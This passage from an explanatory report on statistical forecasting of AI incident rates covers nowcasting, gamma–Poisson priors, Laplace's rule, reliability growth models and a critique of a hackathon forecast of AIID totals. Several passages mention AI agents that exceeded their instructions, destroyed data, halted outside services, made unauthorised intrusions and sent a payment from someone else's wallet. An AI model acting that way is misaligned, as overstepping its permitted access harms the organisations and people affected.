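Trout and colleagues argue that counting prevented harm makes the improvement look smaller than it was. Under-reporting and inflated token counts make it look larger. The size of the fall also depends heavily on which series they compare. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, fell by 12.5% in one year. A forecaster might accept that incidents are growing more slowly than use, but she shouldn't cut her incident rate by 80%, because the incident index itself nearly quadrupled.

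### Incidents that have not yet reached the record

Nowcasting corrects recent incident counts for late reports. It divides each month's count by the share of that month's incidents expected to have been recorded by now. If a month has three recorded incidents and the expected share is 50%, the estimate is six.

The share comes from past delays. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the vehicle delays, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. It fitted better than the exponential and Weibull distributions they also tried. With delays in days, its parameters are μ = 2.84 and σ = 2.59, and the share of events that appear within d days is

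F(d) = Φ((ln d − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The median delay is exp(2.84), or 17 days, far below the observed average of 170, because a few delays are extremely long. According to this curve, 59% of events appear within 30 days, 74% within 90, 82% within 180 and 88% within a year.

Suppose a forecaster finds two serious incidents in the past six months, counting only cases where an agent destroyed data or halted a service at an outside organisation. This matches the rate of four a year used earlier, which gives a 63% chance of another incident within three months. If such incidents came to light at the same pace as the vehicle incidents, only 69% of those from the past six months would be known so far. Two recorded incidents would then suggest 2.9 actual ones, and the probability would rise to 76%. Agent incidents may need a larger correction, since the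 median time to disclosure on Manifold's ledger was 70 days.

Correcting the six-month total works better here than correcting each month, because more than half the months in the vehicle series have no incidents, and dividing zero by any share still gives zero. Dividing by a small share also makes the estimate unreliable. Abraham and colleagues allowed up to a fivefold correction for the latest month of deepfakes, which corresponds to a share of 20%. If five incidents had occurred and each had a 20% chance of having appeared, the corrected estimate would be zero in 33% of cases, five in 41% and ten or more in 26%.

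Abraham and colleagues correct only the latest six months of vehicle incidents, a window chosen so that 95% of observed delays fall within it. But their fitted curve puts 18% of delays beyond six months, which would add about a fifth to a six-month-old count. Follow-up articles may have made the fitted delays too long, since the 75 vehicle incidents have 565 reports between them. Forecasters should measure the delay to the first report. They should also leave out very recent events when fitting the curve, because only those with short delays have been reported so far.

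Delays also change over time. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took years to enter AIID, but after 2021 the median delay was one day. A correction based on delays from the whole history would therefore overstate how many recent incidents are missing.

Late reports also keep raising the totals for earlier periods, as the old events among AIID's mid-2026 entries did. This is called backfill. Booth reports that AIID's incidents for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. If both figures count incidents by the date they occurred, the 2024 total had many more months to collect late reports, so the comparison understates the growth in recorded incidents. A fairer comparison would use saved copies of the database to count each year's incidents after the same amount of time for reports to arrive.

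Dating incidents by when they were reported avoids backfill but can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated vehicle incidents by when they happened, the expected rate rose by 44% every 37 months, but they mention that it declined when they used report dates.

### When the evidence cannot settle the direction

Estimates of harm and use are often so rough that the forecaster can't be sure whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous per use. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that accounts for this uncertainty. The analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event counts as harm, and over what period. She then estimates harm H and exposure E in two periods, using direct measurements if they exist and proxies or expert judgement if they don't. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, she gives no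 answer.

Each estimate gets an uncertainty factor u. The analyst is 95% confident that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A program draws thousands of values from these ranges and calculates for each draw

change in harm per exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

If exposure is growing, the trend is "escalating" when harm per exposure rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure is shrinking, the corresponding labels are "concentrating" and "receding". A draw is unclassifiable if the trend in either exposure or harm per exposure is within about 5% of zero.

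Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of harmful conversations thus fell from 60% to 33%, while their number rose by two-thirds. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

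With the inputs that produced the 58.6%, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the smaller percentage from the larger and labels the rest unclassifiable, so the 58.6% should not be read as the probability that conversations became safer. A forecaster who needs a probability should use the raw percentages, which the program also provides.

These percentages don't account for the biggest doubt about the example, which is how harm was estimated. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's figures for how often its own models gave undesired responses, and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed equally well. The improvement therefore comes almost entirely from one company's assessment of its own products. AIID's matching entries would instead give an increase from 2 harmful conversations in 2024 to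 at least 10,014 in 2025, because two of the 2025 entries describe general patterns involving many users.

Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify three other harms. The first is data breaches at large financial companies after attacks that used AI. In the best available data, breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and nobody knows how many attacks failed. The second is wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. More police forces appear to use the technology, but the known arrests are too few and too haphazardly recorded to show a trend. The third is investment scams with deepfakes. They believe that both victims and attempts are increasing but cannot tell which is growing faster.

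The agent intrusions of 2026 probably couldn't be classified either. No public count of agent-hours exists to divide them by, and the companies' reviews since July have made a given case more likely to come to light. A forecaster can still state her assumptions about each factor and calculate the result. If agents work twice as many hours next year and each hour is as dangerous as now, the expected number of incidents rises from four a year to eight, and the chance of at least one within three months rises from 63% to 86%. To keep that chance at 63%, developers would have to halve the danger per hour.

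## Forecasting with a constant but unknown rate

At a rate of exactly four incidents a year, the chance of at least one within three months is 63%, but a forecaster never knows the rate exactly. Three incidents in ten years could come from a process that averages one every three years, or from one that averages one every eight years but happened to produce more in that decade. A Bayesian forecaster gives each possible rate a weight, updates the weights using the record, and takes the weighted average of the forecasts.

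### From a count to a probability

She starts with a prior, a distribution that describes her beliefs about the incident rate λ before she looks at the record. The usual choice for a Poisson process is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ)

The distribution has shape parameter a and rate parameter b. They act like an imaginary earlier record of a incidents in b years, and the prior mean of λ is a/b.

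If she then observes n events in T years, the probability of that record for a given λ is proportional to λ^n × exp(−λT). Multiplying this by the prior gives

λ^(a + n − 1) × exp(−(b + T)λ)

which is a gamma distribution again, with shape a + n and rate b + T. So she only has to add the real events to the imaginary ones and the real years to the imaginary years. The updated distribution is the posterior.

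For any particular λ, the chance of no event in the next h years is exp(−λh). She averages this over the posterior:

P(no event in the next h) = (b + T)^(a + n) / Γ(a + n) × ∫ λ^(a + n − 1) × exp(−(b + T + h)λ) dλ

Here Γ is the gamma function, and the integral runs from zero to infinity. It equals Γ(a + n) / (b + T + h)^(a + n), so the gamma functions cancel and leave

P(no event in the next h) = ((b + T) / (b + T + h))^(a + n)

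If three events occurred in the past ten years and a forecaster assumes that the rate is exactly 0.3 a year, the chance of at least one event in the next year is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. If she instead uses a prior with a = 0.5 and b = 0, the chance is 1 − (10/11)^3.5, or 28%. The two forecasts are close, but the second method also measures her uncertainty about the rate. Her posterior gives a 90% probability that the rate is between 0.11 and 0.70 a year. The chance of at least one event in a year is 10% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one.

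The prior's extra half-event raises the forecast by increasing the average rate from 0.3 to 0.35. If the rate were known to be 0.35, the forecast would be 30%. Uncertainty about the rate lowers it to 28%, because when the rate is high, many of the additional events fall in years that would have had one anyway.

The forecaster can also adjust the formula for late reports. If only a share q of a period's incidents has been reported so far, the forecaster replaces T with qT. If reports arrived at the same pace as the vehicle reports, the past six months would count as about four months. This adjustment works even when no incidents have been reported, whereas dividing a count of zero by q still gives zero.

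Under this model, the number of events in a future period follows a negative binomial distribution. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses that distribution to estimate how common different kinds of incident with large language models are, in order to check a ranking by security experts. Software had sorted the incidents into 20 categories, and in one of them only 13% of its labels were correct. The model corrects for such errors, but the correction requires further priors. For 16 categories, nobody had measured what share of the incidents the software found in one part of the data, so the model uses a prior for that share with a mean of about 1%. At 1%, each recorded incident would represent about a hundred actual ones, so the estimate depends heavily on this prior. The model was also fitted to counts and not to the times between incidents,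 so it does not test whether the rate was constant.

### A record with no events

A stricter threshold makes it more likely that the record contains no events. Dividing zero events by ten years then gives an estimated rate of zero, which is not credible.

Engineers have the same problem with reliable equipment. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often power sources suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid, and some never did in the four years it covers. Estimating their rate as zero would remove them from the risk calculation, however much power they supply. The study therefore gives each of six technologies, such as nuclear and wind, its own gamma prior. The estimate for a wind farm with no disconnections comes mainly from the wind prior, while the estimate for a heavily used interconnector with 53 disconnections comes almost entirely from its own record.

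AI forecasters rarely have such a class to draw on, so they tend to use priors meant to contain very little information. The table gives the chance of at least one event in the next year after a ten-year record, with b = 0 throughout.

| Events in ten years | Rate assumed to equal n/T | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No answer | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 25% | 28% | 32% |
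| 10 | 63% | 61% | 63% | 65% |

The choice of prior hardly matters when there have been ten events. When there have been none, raising a from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the forecast, and setting a to 0 gives no usable posterior.

The case for a = 0.5, known as the Jeffreys prior, is that a forecaster reaches the same beliefs whether she works with the rate or with the average gap. The case for a = 1, the flat prior, is that it gives every rate the same density. In automated driving, the choice affects how far a company has to test a car. To be 95% sure that dangerous failures happen less than once per million miles, the company needs 3.0 million miles without a failure under the flat prior and 1.9 million under the Jeffreys prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses this choice, objects that the Jeffreys prior favours rates near zero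 and so isn't neutral.

Neither argument is decisive. A forecaster whose record contains no incidents should give both figures, 5% and 9%, unless she has background information to put into the prior.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Many forecasters use an older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, for the same purpose. After S successes in N trials, the rule gives the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1) / (N + 2). A "success" is whatever the forecaster is counting, including disasters. The rule follows from a prior in which every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends the rule for estimating how often a sensor fails to detect an intruder, because the observed share of failures ignores uncertainty. For a sensor that passed all of 100 tests, the rule gives a failure probability of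 1 in 102.

Tests of a sensor are separate trials, but a forecaster has to choose how to divide a decade into trials, and that choice affects the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One applies the rule to the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other applies it to ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

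They disagree because they started from different priors. Before any observations, the first seismologist gave a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2. The second initially gave each year an even chance of an earthquake, which implies a probability of only 1/11 for ten years without one. Dividing years into months also changes the prior, but the effect is smaller. For three incidents in ten years, Laplace's rule gives a 33.3% chance of another in the next year if the trials are years, and 31.8% if they are months.

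Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a Poisson process. They look for a prior that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in years or months, and the only one is proportional to 1/λ, which is the gamma prior with a = 0 and b = 0. Since it fails when there are no events, they add one "virtual success". They add it to every record, because otherwise a record with no events and a record with one would give the same forecast. The result for a fixed observation period is

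P(no event in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

This is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = 0. It gives 9% for the ten-year record with no events and 32% for a ten-year record with three.

The virtual success can matter a lot when few events have been recorded. Sevilla and Erdil use Chile's three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 2010 and 2015 to forecast the seven and a half years to 2030. Their worked example leaves out the virtual success and gives a 62% chance of another such earthquake. The rule they recommend includes it and would give 77%. With 14 earthquakes since 1906, the chance is 56% without the virtual success and 58% with it. They warn that the rule is too aggressive when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, and that it doesn't suit forecasts much longer than the record.

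Laplace's original rule gives probabilities that are too high in the same situation. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The article explains a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. The report treats Laplace's rule as one member of a family of rules. Davidson sets the chance of success in the first trial by looking at comparable technologies and mathematical conjectures. He also chooses the number of virtual successes, which determines how firmly the forecaster holds her initial view. If she starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and one virtual success, a hundred years without success reduce that chance to 1 in 200. With ten virtual successes, they reduce it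 only to 1 in 110.

The same settings work for incidents. One virtual success and a yearly chance of 1 in 100 correspond to a = 1 and b = 100. After ten years without an event, the forecast for the next year is 0.9%, about a tenth of the forecast with b = 0. A forecaster who uses such a prior should explain where the 1 in 100 comes from, because ten years without an event barely change it.

### When the clock should start

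For a new technology, people can disagree about how long the record is. If the record starts at the first known event, that event is certain to be in it and so gives no information about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil therefore leave it out of the count, which changes the exponent in their formula from S + 1 to S.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, used Laplace's rule to estimate an 11.3% chance of another solar storm as strong as the 1859 one within ten years. That calculation measures time from the 1859 storm and also counts that storm as a success. Sevilla and Erdil's rule would give 1 − 165/175, or 5.7%. Samotsvety also reasoned that after 165 years without such a storm, there is an even chance of another 165 years without one, which gave 4.1% per decade. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives the same even chance over 165 years, but its figure for the first decade is higher because its forecast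 declines as years pass without a storm, while Samotsvety assumed the same chance in every decade.

For AI agents, the starting date can change the forecast more than the prior does. The lower count is five incidents above the unauthorised-access threshold between April and September 2026. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, this count gives an 89% chance of another within three months if the observation period starts in April, or 84% if the forecaster leaves out the first incident because she chose April to fit it. Starting in January gives 79%, and starting in July 2025, when Manifold's ledger begins, gives 63%. The last two figures assume no earlier incidents, and all four ignore the cases companies are still reviewing.

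For AGI, Davidson starts counting years of failure from the point before which failure is very weak evidence about later chances. He puts most weight on 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, but also considers dates such as 1945, when the first digital computer was built. If the count started in ancient times, the model would assume that AGI was as likely to be built in a given year of the Roman era as in a year today. Davidson avoids this by giving early years less weight, in proportion to world population or economic growth. With this correction, the choice of starting date doesn't change his conclusions much.

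By the same reasoning, the observation period for agent intrusions should start when agents could act on outside systems and people were letting them do so. The lack of intrusions in 2019 is not evidence about their rate, because these agents didn't exist then. But agents gained this access gradually, so there is no obvious start date. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* similarly argued that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial for AGI.

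Measuring the record in hours of use would largely avoid the problem, because a month with few agents at work would count for little. But nobody publishes the total number of agent-hours, and different measures of activity can give very different answers. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as a trial, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power yet used to develop an AI system.

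### Why the forecast falls while the hazard stays the same

Suppose a forecaster has seen four incidents in one year and uses a = 0.5 and b = 0. Her forecast is a 63% chance of at least one incident in the next three months. If six months pass without an incident, her forecast for the following three months falls to 50%. If an incident then happens, her forecast rises to 57%.

The hazard is constant in every scenario she considers possible. Her forecast falls over the quiet months and rises after the new incident only because her beliefs about the rate change. Six quiet months are more likely if the rate is low, so they shift her beliefs towards low rates, and the new incident shifts them back.

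Her average estimate of the rate after a further quiet period h is

(a + n) / (b + T + h)

which keeps falling as h grows. As a description of her beliefs, this is a declining hazard. A physical hazard that declines is a different thing. An operator's staff might, for instance, find and repair more faults with every week after an incident, so that the system really is safer in the sixth month than in the first.

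More data would help distinguish the two. After ten years with 40 incidents, the same forecaster would also start at 63%, but six quiet months would lower her forecast only to 61%. If she knew the rate, the quiet months wouldn't lower her forecast at all. If instead repairs after each incident were making the system safer, her forecast should fall during quiet spells however long the record was, and a longer record would show the decline more clearly.

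If the rate is constant, the forecast depends only on the number of events and the length of the record, not on when the events happened. A ten-year record with three incidents gives a 28% chance of another in the next year, whether all three happened in the first year or the last. Most people would be more worried if they happened in the last year. They may be right, but they are then assuming that the rate has changed or that incidents affect one another, and they need a different model.

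### Pooling unlike developers and systems

A forecaster can get a longer record by combining several developers. Ten developers observed for one year provide ten developer-years, and three incidents among them again give a 28% chance of an incident in a developer's next year. If the ten are much alike, the combined record is as informative as ten years of observing one of them. If they differ, the 28% is an average that may not match any of them, and the 90% range of 0.11 to 0.70 incidents a year doesn't measure how much their rates differ.

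Suppose one developer averages two incidents a year and nine others average 0.1 each. Applying the overall average of 0.29 to every developer gives each a 25% chance of an incident within a year, but the true chance is 86% for the first and about 10% for each of the others. For the whole industry, the pooled rate of 2.9 a year correctly gives a 52% chance of at least one incident within three months. The pooled rate stops being correct when the mix of developers changes. If the first developer shut down, the industry's three-month chance would drop to 20%, although the other nine had not become any safer.

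Pooling can also make a constant hazard look like a declining one. Proschan examined failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, reprinted from 1963). In the combined data, the failure rate seemed to fall as time passed without a failure. For each aircraft separately, however, the gaps between failures followed an exponential distribution, so each aircraft had a constant hazard, which differed from one aircraft to another.

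Long gaps come mostly from the reliable aircraft. Similarly, if half the gaps in a data set come from a developer with four incidents a year and half from a developer with one, the average hazard immediately after an incident is 2.5 a year. It is 1.5 among gaps that have already lasted six months and 1.1 among those that have lasted a year, because nearly all the gaps that long come from the safer developer. The same arithmetic lowers the forecaster's estimate in a quiet spell, although she is averaging over the rates that one system might have, rather than over systems whose rates actually differ.

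A forecaster can compromise between pooling all developers and treating each one alone by using the group as a prior, as the electricity study does with its six technologies. Suppose the incident rates of comparable developers roughly follow a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 2, which has a mean of 0.25 incidents a year. A developer with no incidents in two years would then have an 11% chance of at least one in the next year, and a developer with three incidents in the same period would have a 54% chance. Using only each developer's own record and treating the estimated rate as exact would give 0% and 78%.

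With only a handful of developers and incidents, the group prior is partly guesswork. Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so an empty record from a company that discloses little is weaker evidence of a low rate than the formula assumes. The forecaster can allow for this by giving that company a smaller q, but she has to guess how much it has left out.

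## Models in which the rate changes over time

If all three incidents in a ten-year record happened in the last year, a forecaster may suspect that the rate jumped at the start of that year. Discarding the nine earlier years would raise her estimated chance of another incident within a year from 28% to 1 − (1/2)^3.5, or 91%. That is probably too high, because she chose the date of the jump after seeing when the incidents happened. But if a new kind of AI product came into use that year, 28% is probably too low. With a changing-rate model, she can state her assumptions about when and how fast the rate changed, and check how much her forecast depends on them.

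### Adding up a changing rate

Like the constant-rate model, a changing-rate Poisson process assumes that the numbers of events in non-overlapping periods are independent and that events come one at a time. Its rate is a function of time, λ(t), so the expected number of events in a period can depend on when the period occurs as well as on its length.

To find the chance that a period has no events, the forecaster again cuts it into short slots of length δ. A slot at time u is empty with probability about 1 − λ(u)δ. Multiplying these probabilities together and letting the slots shrink gives exp(−M), where M is the integral of the rate over the period from t to t + h:

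M = ∫ λ(u) du

M is also the expected number of events in the period. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution with mean M, so

P(at least one event between t and t + h) = 1 − exp(−M)

Suppose the rate is four incidents a year today and doubles every year. Over the next three months, the expected number of incidents, M, is 1.09, and the chance of at least one is 66%, slightly above the 63% for a constant rate. For the three months that start half a year from now, M is 1.54 and the chance is 79%. A forecaster who knows λ(t) would give the same 79% whether the first six months bring no incidents or ten. An incident is therefore more likely after a quiet half-year than it was before, but only because the rate has risen.

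Three forms of the rate λ(t) are common. In exponential growth, λ(t) = exp(a + bt), the rate grows by the same percentage every year and doubles every ln 2 / b years. In a power law, λ(t) = c × t^k, where t is the time since some starting date. If k is positive, the rate keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows. In a change-point model, the rate has one value before a certain date and another after it.

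These forms can fit the same past data and still give very different forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 233 incidents in AIID for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Each curve below passes through both counts.

| Form of the rate | Expected count in 2026 | Expected count in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump at the start of 2025, no growth since | 362 | 362 |
| Power law starting in 2020, when AIID launched | About 520 | About 1,500 |
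| Exponential growth | About 560 | About 3,300 |

The power law also depends on its starting date. If it starts in 2010 instead of 2020, the figure for 2030 rises to about 2,300. The choice between steady growth curves matters much less for a forecast of the next few months, because the curves have little time to diverge.

### Fitting the rate with Poisson regression

Poisson regression estimates such a curve from counts. For exponential growth with a known amount of use, the expected count μ in each year is

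log(μ) = a + bt + log(exposure)

The last term, called the offset, makes the trend describe incidents per unit of use, as in the deepfake model. The software finds the a and b that make the observed counts n most probable by maximising the sum of n × log(μ) − μ over all years.

The offset can reverse the sign of the trend. In Mengesha and colleagues' vehicle figures, crashes nearly doubled in 2025, but crashes per mile fell by 42%. To forecast crashes in 2026, the forecaster also has to forecast miles. If miles double, she should expect about 1,180 crashes with another 42% fall in crashes per mile, or about 2,040 with no change.

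### Repair and the Goel–Okumoto model

The number of incidents rises as people use AI systems more and falls as developers repair them. Software engineers have long studied the effect of repairs with reliability growth models, which forecast a program's failures while its developers find and fix the faults that cause them. Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the best-known of these models in 1979.

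In their model, a program starts with an unknown number of faults, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean N. Each fault has the same constant hazard b of causing a failure, independently of the others. When a failure occurs, programmers immediately remove the fault that caused it and add no new ones.

The chance that a given fault has caused its failure by time t is 1 − exp(−bt). The expected number of failures by then is therefore N × (1 − exp(−bt)), and the rate at time t is

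λ(t) = b × N × exp(−bt)

The incident rate is the expected number of faults still in the program multiplied by b, the rate at which each fault causes an incident. If a system is expected to start with eight faults, and each has an even chance of causing an incident within a year, the expected number of incidents is four in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. The chance of at least one incident falls from 98% in the first year to 86% in the second and 63% in the third.

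This forecast doesn't depend on how many incidents have already happened. Each repair removes a fault, but a year with many incidents also suggests that the system started with more faults. The two effects cancel exactly because the initial number of faults follows a Poisson distribution. If the engineers knew that the system started with exactly eight faults, each repair would lower the hazard by an eighth of its starting value, and the process would no longer be Poisson.

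In the Goel–Okumoto model, doubling the hours of use doubles b, so the faults are found sooner, but the expected total stays at eight. In a regression with an offset, by contrast, doubling the hours doubles the number of incidents for as long as the higher use lasts.

Some AI incidents fit this description. Anthropic's breaches during misconfigured tests, for example, came from a set-up that staff could correct. But a model's tendency to exceed its instructions is harder to treat as a single fault, since further training may suppress it in some situations and not in others. The assumption of immediate repair is also doubtful. OpenAI took about three months to discover the payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, so whatever allowed it may have remained in place until then.

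Frequent releases weaken the assumption that the stock of faults is finite. Suppose the developer in the example releases a new model every year, each with an expected eight new faults, and keeps the old ones running. The expected number of incidents is then four in the first year, six in the second and seven in the third, and it approaches eight a year. If the developer instead withdraws each old model when its successor comes out, the expected number is four every year. In both cases the expected yearly total never falls, even though the developer repairs every fault as soon as it causes an incident. A forecaster who fitted the Goel–Okumoto model to the first AI model's incidents would find a real decline and wrongly predict the same decline across all the developer's models.

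### A forecast of yearly incident totals

In 2025, a team at a forecasting hackathon run by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, two AI safety organisations, fitted a model with a changing incident rate to AIID's data. Their entry placed first out of more than 35.

The team counted incidents by year and fitted a Poisson regression with time as the explanatory variable and no measure of exposure. Recorded incidents had begun to rise faster around 2021, so the team allowed the growth rate to change in that year. They gave recent years more weight so that the model would respond quickly if growth sped up. They then adjusted the results to prevent the yearly total from falling. Since 2025 was not over, they estimated its total by dividing the count so far by the share of a year's incidents that the database had usually contained by the same month.

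A second model divided each total among seven risk domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and gave extra weight to domains whose share had recently risen sharply. To estimate the uncertainty, the team ran simulations that varied the fitted curve and the domains' shares and drew growth from a negative binomial distribution. The prediction interval covered the middle 90% of the simulated totals.

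The team tested the model by forecasting the number of incidents in 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only the counts from earlier years. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204, and the actual counts in their data were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that multiplied the average of the previous three years by recent growth. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but it forecast only 160 for 2024, when incidents surged.

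The median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, which implies growth of about 45% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 was roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team summarised this as a 6- to 11-fold increase.

### Weaknesses in the backtests and the headline

The backtests were not entirely blind, because the team knew the later counts when they decided to let growth change in 2021. A forecaster at the end of 2022 would have had only one year of evidence for that change. The tests also looked just one year ahead, so they provide little support for a forecast five years ahead.

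The evidence for the prediction intervals is weaker still. A setting in the model controls how much growth can vary. With this setting near 0.60, the 2023 count fell outside its interval. The team raised it to 0.686, which put all three yearly counts inside their intervals, and then reported full coverage for the same three years. They called the intervals well calibrated and slightly conservative, but they had chosen the width to produce that result. Even without tuning, three hits would prove little, because intervals that contain the true value only 70% of the time would contain all three counts 34% of the time.

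The interval widths look odd. The reported average relative width in the backtests is 1.68, but the width of the 2030 interval is only about 0.66 times its median. If both figures measure width relative to the size of the count, the model's interval is proportionally narrower for 2030 than its intervals were for one year ahead.

The model forecasts a continuing rise partly because the team ruled out falling totals, so it could not have forecast a decline from any cause. The team acknowledges that incidents might level off once AI adoption is complete, and that the forecast covers recorded incidents rather than all harm.

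The 6- to 11-fold increase comes from dividing the interval for 2030 by 215. The team describes 215 as the figure for 2025, but it is also their count for 2024, and Booth reported that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. Dividing by the model's median for 2025, 302, gives a 4- to 8-fold increase, and dividing by Stanford HAI's count of 362 gives about 3.5- to 7-fold.

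### The forecast against later counts

The forecast for 2025 was too low. Its median was 302 incidents, but the technology magazine Voice&Data reported 346 in AIID, citing an analysis by Cybernews, and Stanford HAI reported 362. Neither figure is final, because the database is still receiving older incidents. Atherton lists 74 incidents from 2025 among the entries added from February to July 2026. The total at the end of July could have been as high as 436, if Stanford HAI's count included none of these.

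The team's data may not include every incident in the database. They counted 215 incidents in 2024, while Stanford HAI gives 233, perhaps because the team needed incidents that already had a risk label. If their data would have missed the same share in 2025, the figure to compare with 302 is about 334, which is still 11% higher.

The forecasts for individual domains were less accurate than the forecast for the total. For malicious use, which includes fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, the median forecast for 2025 was 76 incidents, but Cybernews counted 132 cases of fraud alone. Its categories differ from those in the forecast, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The forecasts for some other domains were probably too high, which partly offset this error in the total.

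The result for 2026 is not yet known. Atherton's lists contain 166 incidents dated 2026 by the end of July, against a forecast median of 438 for the whole year. The months from January to April are a better guide because the editors have had longer to add their incidents. The database had 75 incidents from those months by the end of April and 110 by the end of July. The July count is equivalent to 330 a year, well below 438, but it had grown by almost half in three months. Some late additions come from deliberate searches. From February to April, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed.

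The forecast for 2030 also depends on whether editors can keep up with new incidents. The team notes that one person compiled half of the database's reports. Atherton's roundups for August 2025 to July 2026 cover 466 new entries, including incidents from any year. Editors would have to work about four times as fast to record 1,902 incidents from 2030 within a year. If they couldn't, the recorded total would level off even if harm kept growing.

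### When counts vary more than a Poisson model allows

Under a plain Poisson model with a mean of 302, an error as large as the one for 2025 would have been very unlikely. The standard deviation would be about 17, so 90% of counts would fall between roughly 274 and 331, and the probability of a count of 362 or more would be below one in a thousand.

For overdispersed counts, the usual choice is the negative binomial distribution, which Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes. Instead of treating the forecast μ as exact, the forecaster assumes that each year's true mean is drawn from a gamma distribution around μ, and that the count then follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. The variance of the count becomes

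variance = μ + μ²/k

where a smaller k means more variation. With k = 20, the true mean typically differs from μ by about 22%. The standard deviation for 2025 would then be about 70, and the probability of 362 or more would be about one in five. The error would be unremarkable.

At large counts, the extra term dominates. At small counts, which matter more for serious incidents, its main effect is on the chance of having none:

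P(no events) = (k / (k + μ))^k

If one incident is expected in three months, the Poisson chance of at least one is 63%. A negative binomial distribution with k = 1 lowers that chance to 50% and raises the chance of four or more from 2% to 6%. The expected number is the same, but more of the incidents fall in quarters that have several.

Fitting a negative binomial distribution does not explain why the counts vary. The rate may have changed for reasons that affect everyone, such as the release of a popular tool. One incident may have triggered others. Editors may have added many incidents from one country after a search, as they did for Kosovo. All of these can produce the same distribution of yearly totals, but they call for different forecasts after an incident. The forecaster should expect more incidents for months if a tool has raised the rate for the whole year, but the danger may pass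 within weeks if incidents trigger one another.

### What yearly totals leave out

Even a model that forecasts every yearly total correctly can give a poor forecast for the next three months. Suppose that exactly four serious incidents happen every year. If one happens each quarter, the chance of at least one in a given quarter is 100%. If each falls on a random date, independently of the others, the chance is 1 − (3/4)^4, or 68%. If all four come in a single week, and that week is equally likely to fall in any quarter, the chance is 25%. The yearly totals are the same in all three cases, so a regression on them gives the same fit.

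The forecasts also differ after an incident. If incidents come once a quarter, the forecaster can expect no more that quarter, but if four come in a week, she should expect three more within days of the first. To find out which pattern is closer to reality, she needs dates for individual incidents that are accurate to within days. AIID's placeholder dates would often be too imprecise.

Most of the incidents counted in the hackathon forecast would also not meet a strict severity threshold. Deepfakes account for 179 of the 346 incidents that Cybernews analysed. If 1% of the 438 incidents forecast for 2026 were serious enough to count, there would be 4.4 serious incidents that year and, at a constant rate within the year, a 67% chance of at least one in three months. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 89%. The forecaster would have to estimate the share separately, from a few serious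 cases, and the share could change from year to year even if the total matched the forecast exactly.

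## Models in which past incidents change the hazard

In the models so far, an incident affects the forecast only by changing the forecaster's beliefs about the rate. But an incident can also change the hazard itself, by making operators more careful or by giving attackers a method to copy. Renewal, self-correcting and Hawkes processes are the standard models of these effects.

### Renewal processes and the Weibull hazard

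In a renewal process, the gaps between events are independent of each other and all follow the same distribution. *A Renewal Model of Intrusion* (Tolpin, 2017) describes it as a simple model for systems that keep returning to a state equivalent to their initial one. An example is a machine in which an engineer replaces the worn part with an identical new one after every failure. The hazard in a renewal process depends only on the time since the last event. The constant-rate Poisson process is the special case in which the gaps are exponentially distributed.

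A common choice for other cases is the Weibull distribution. Its hazard at time t after the last event is

h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k − 1)

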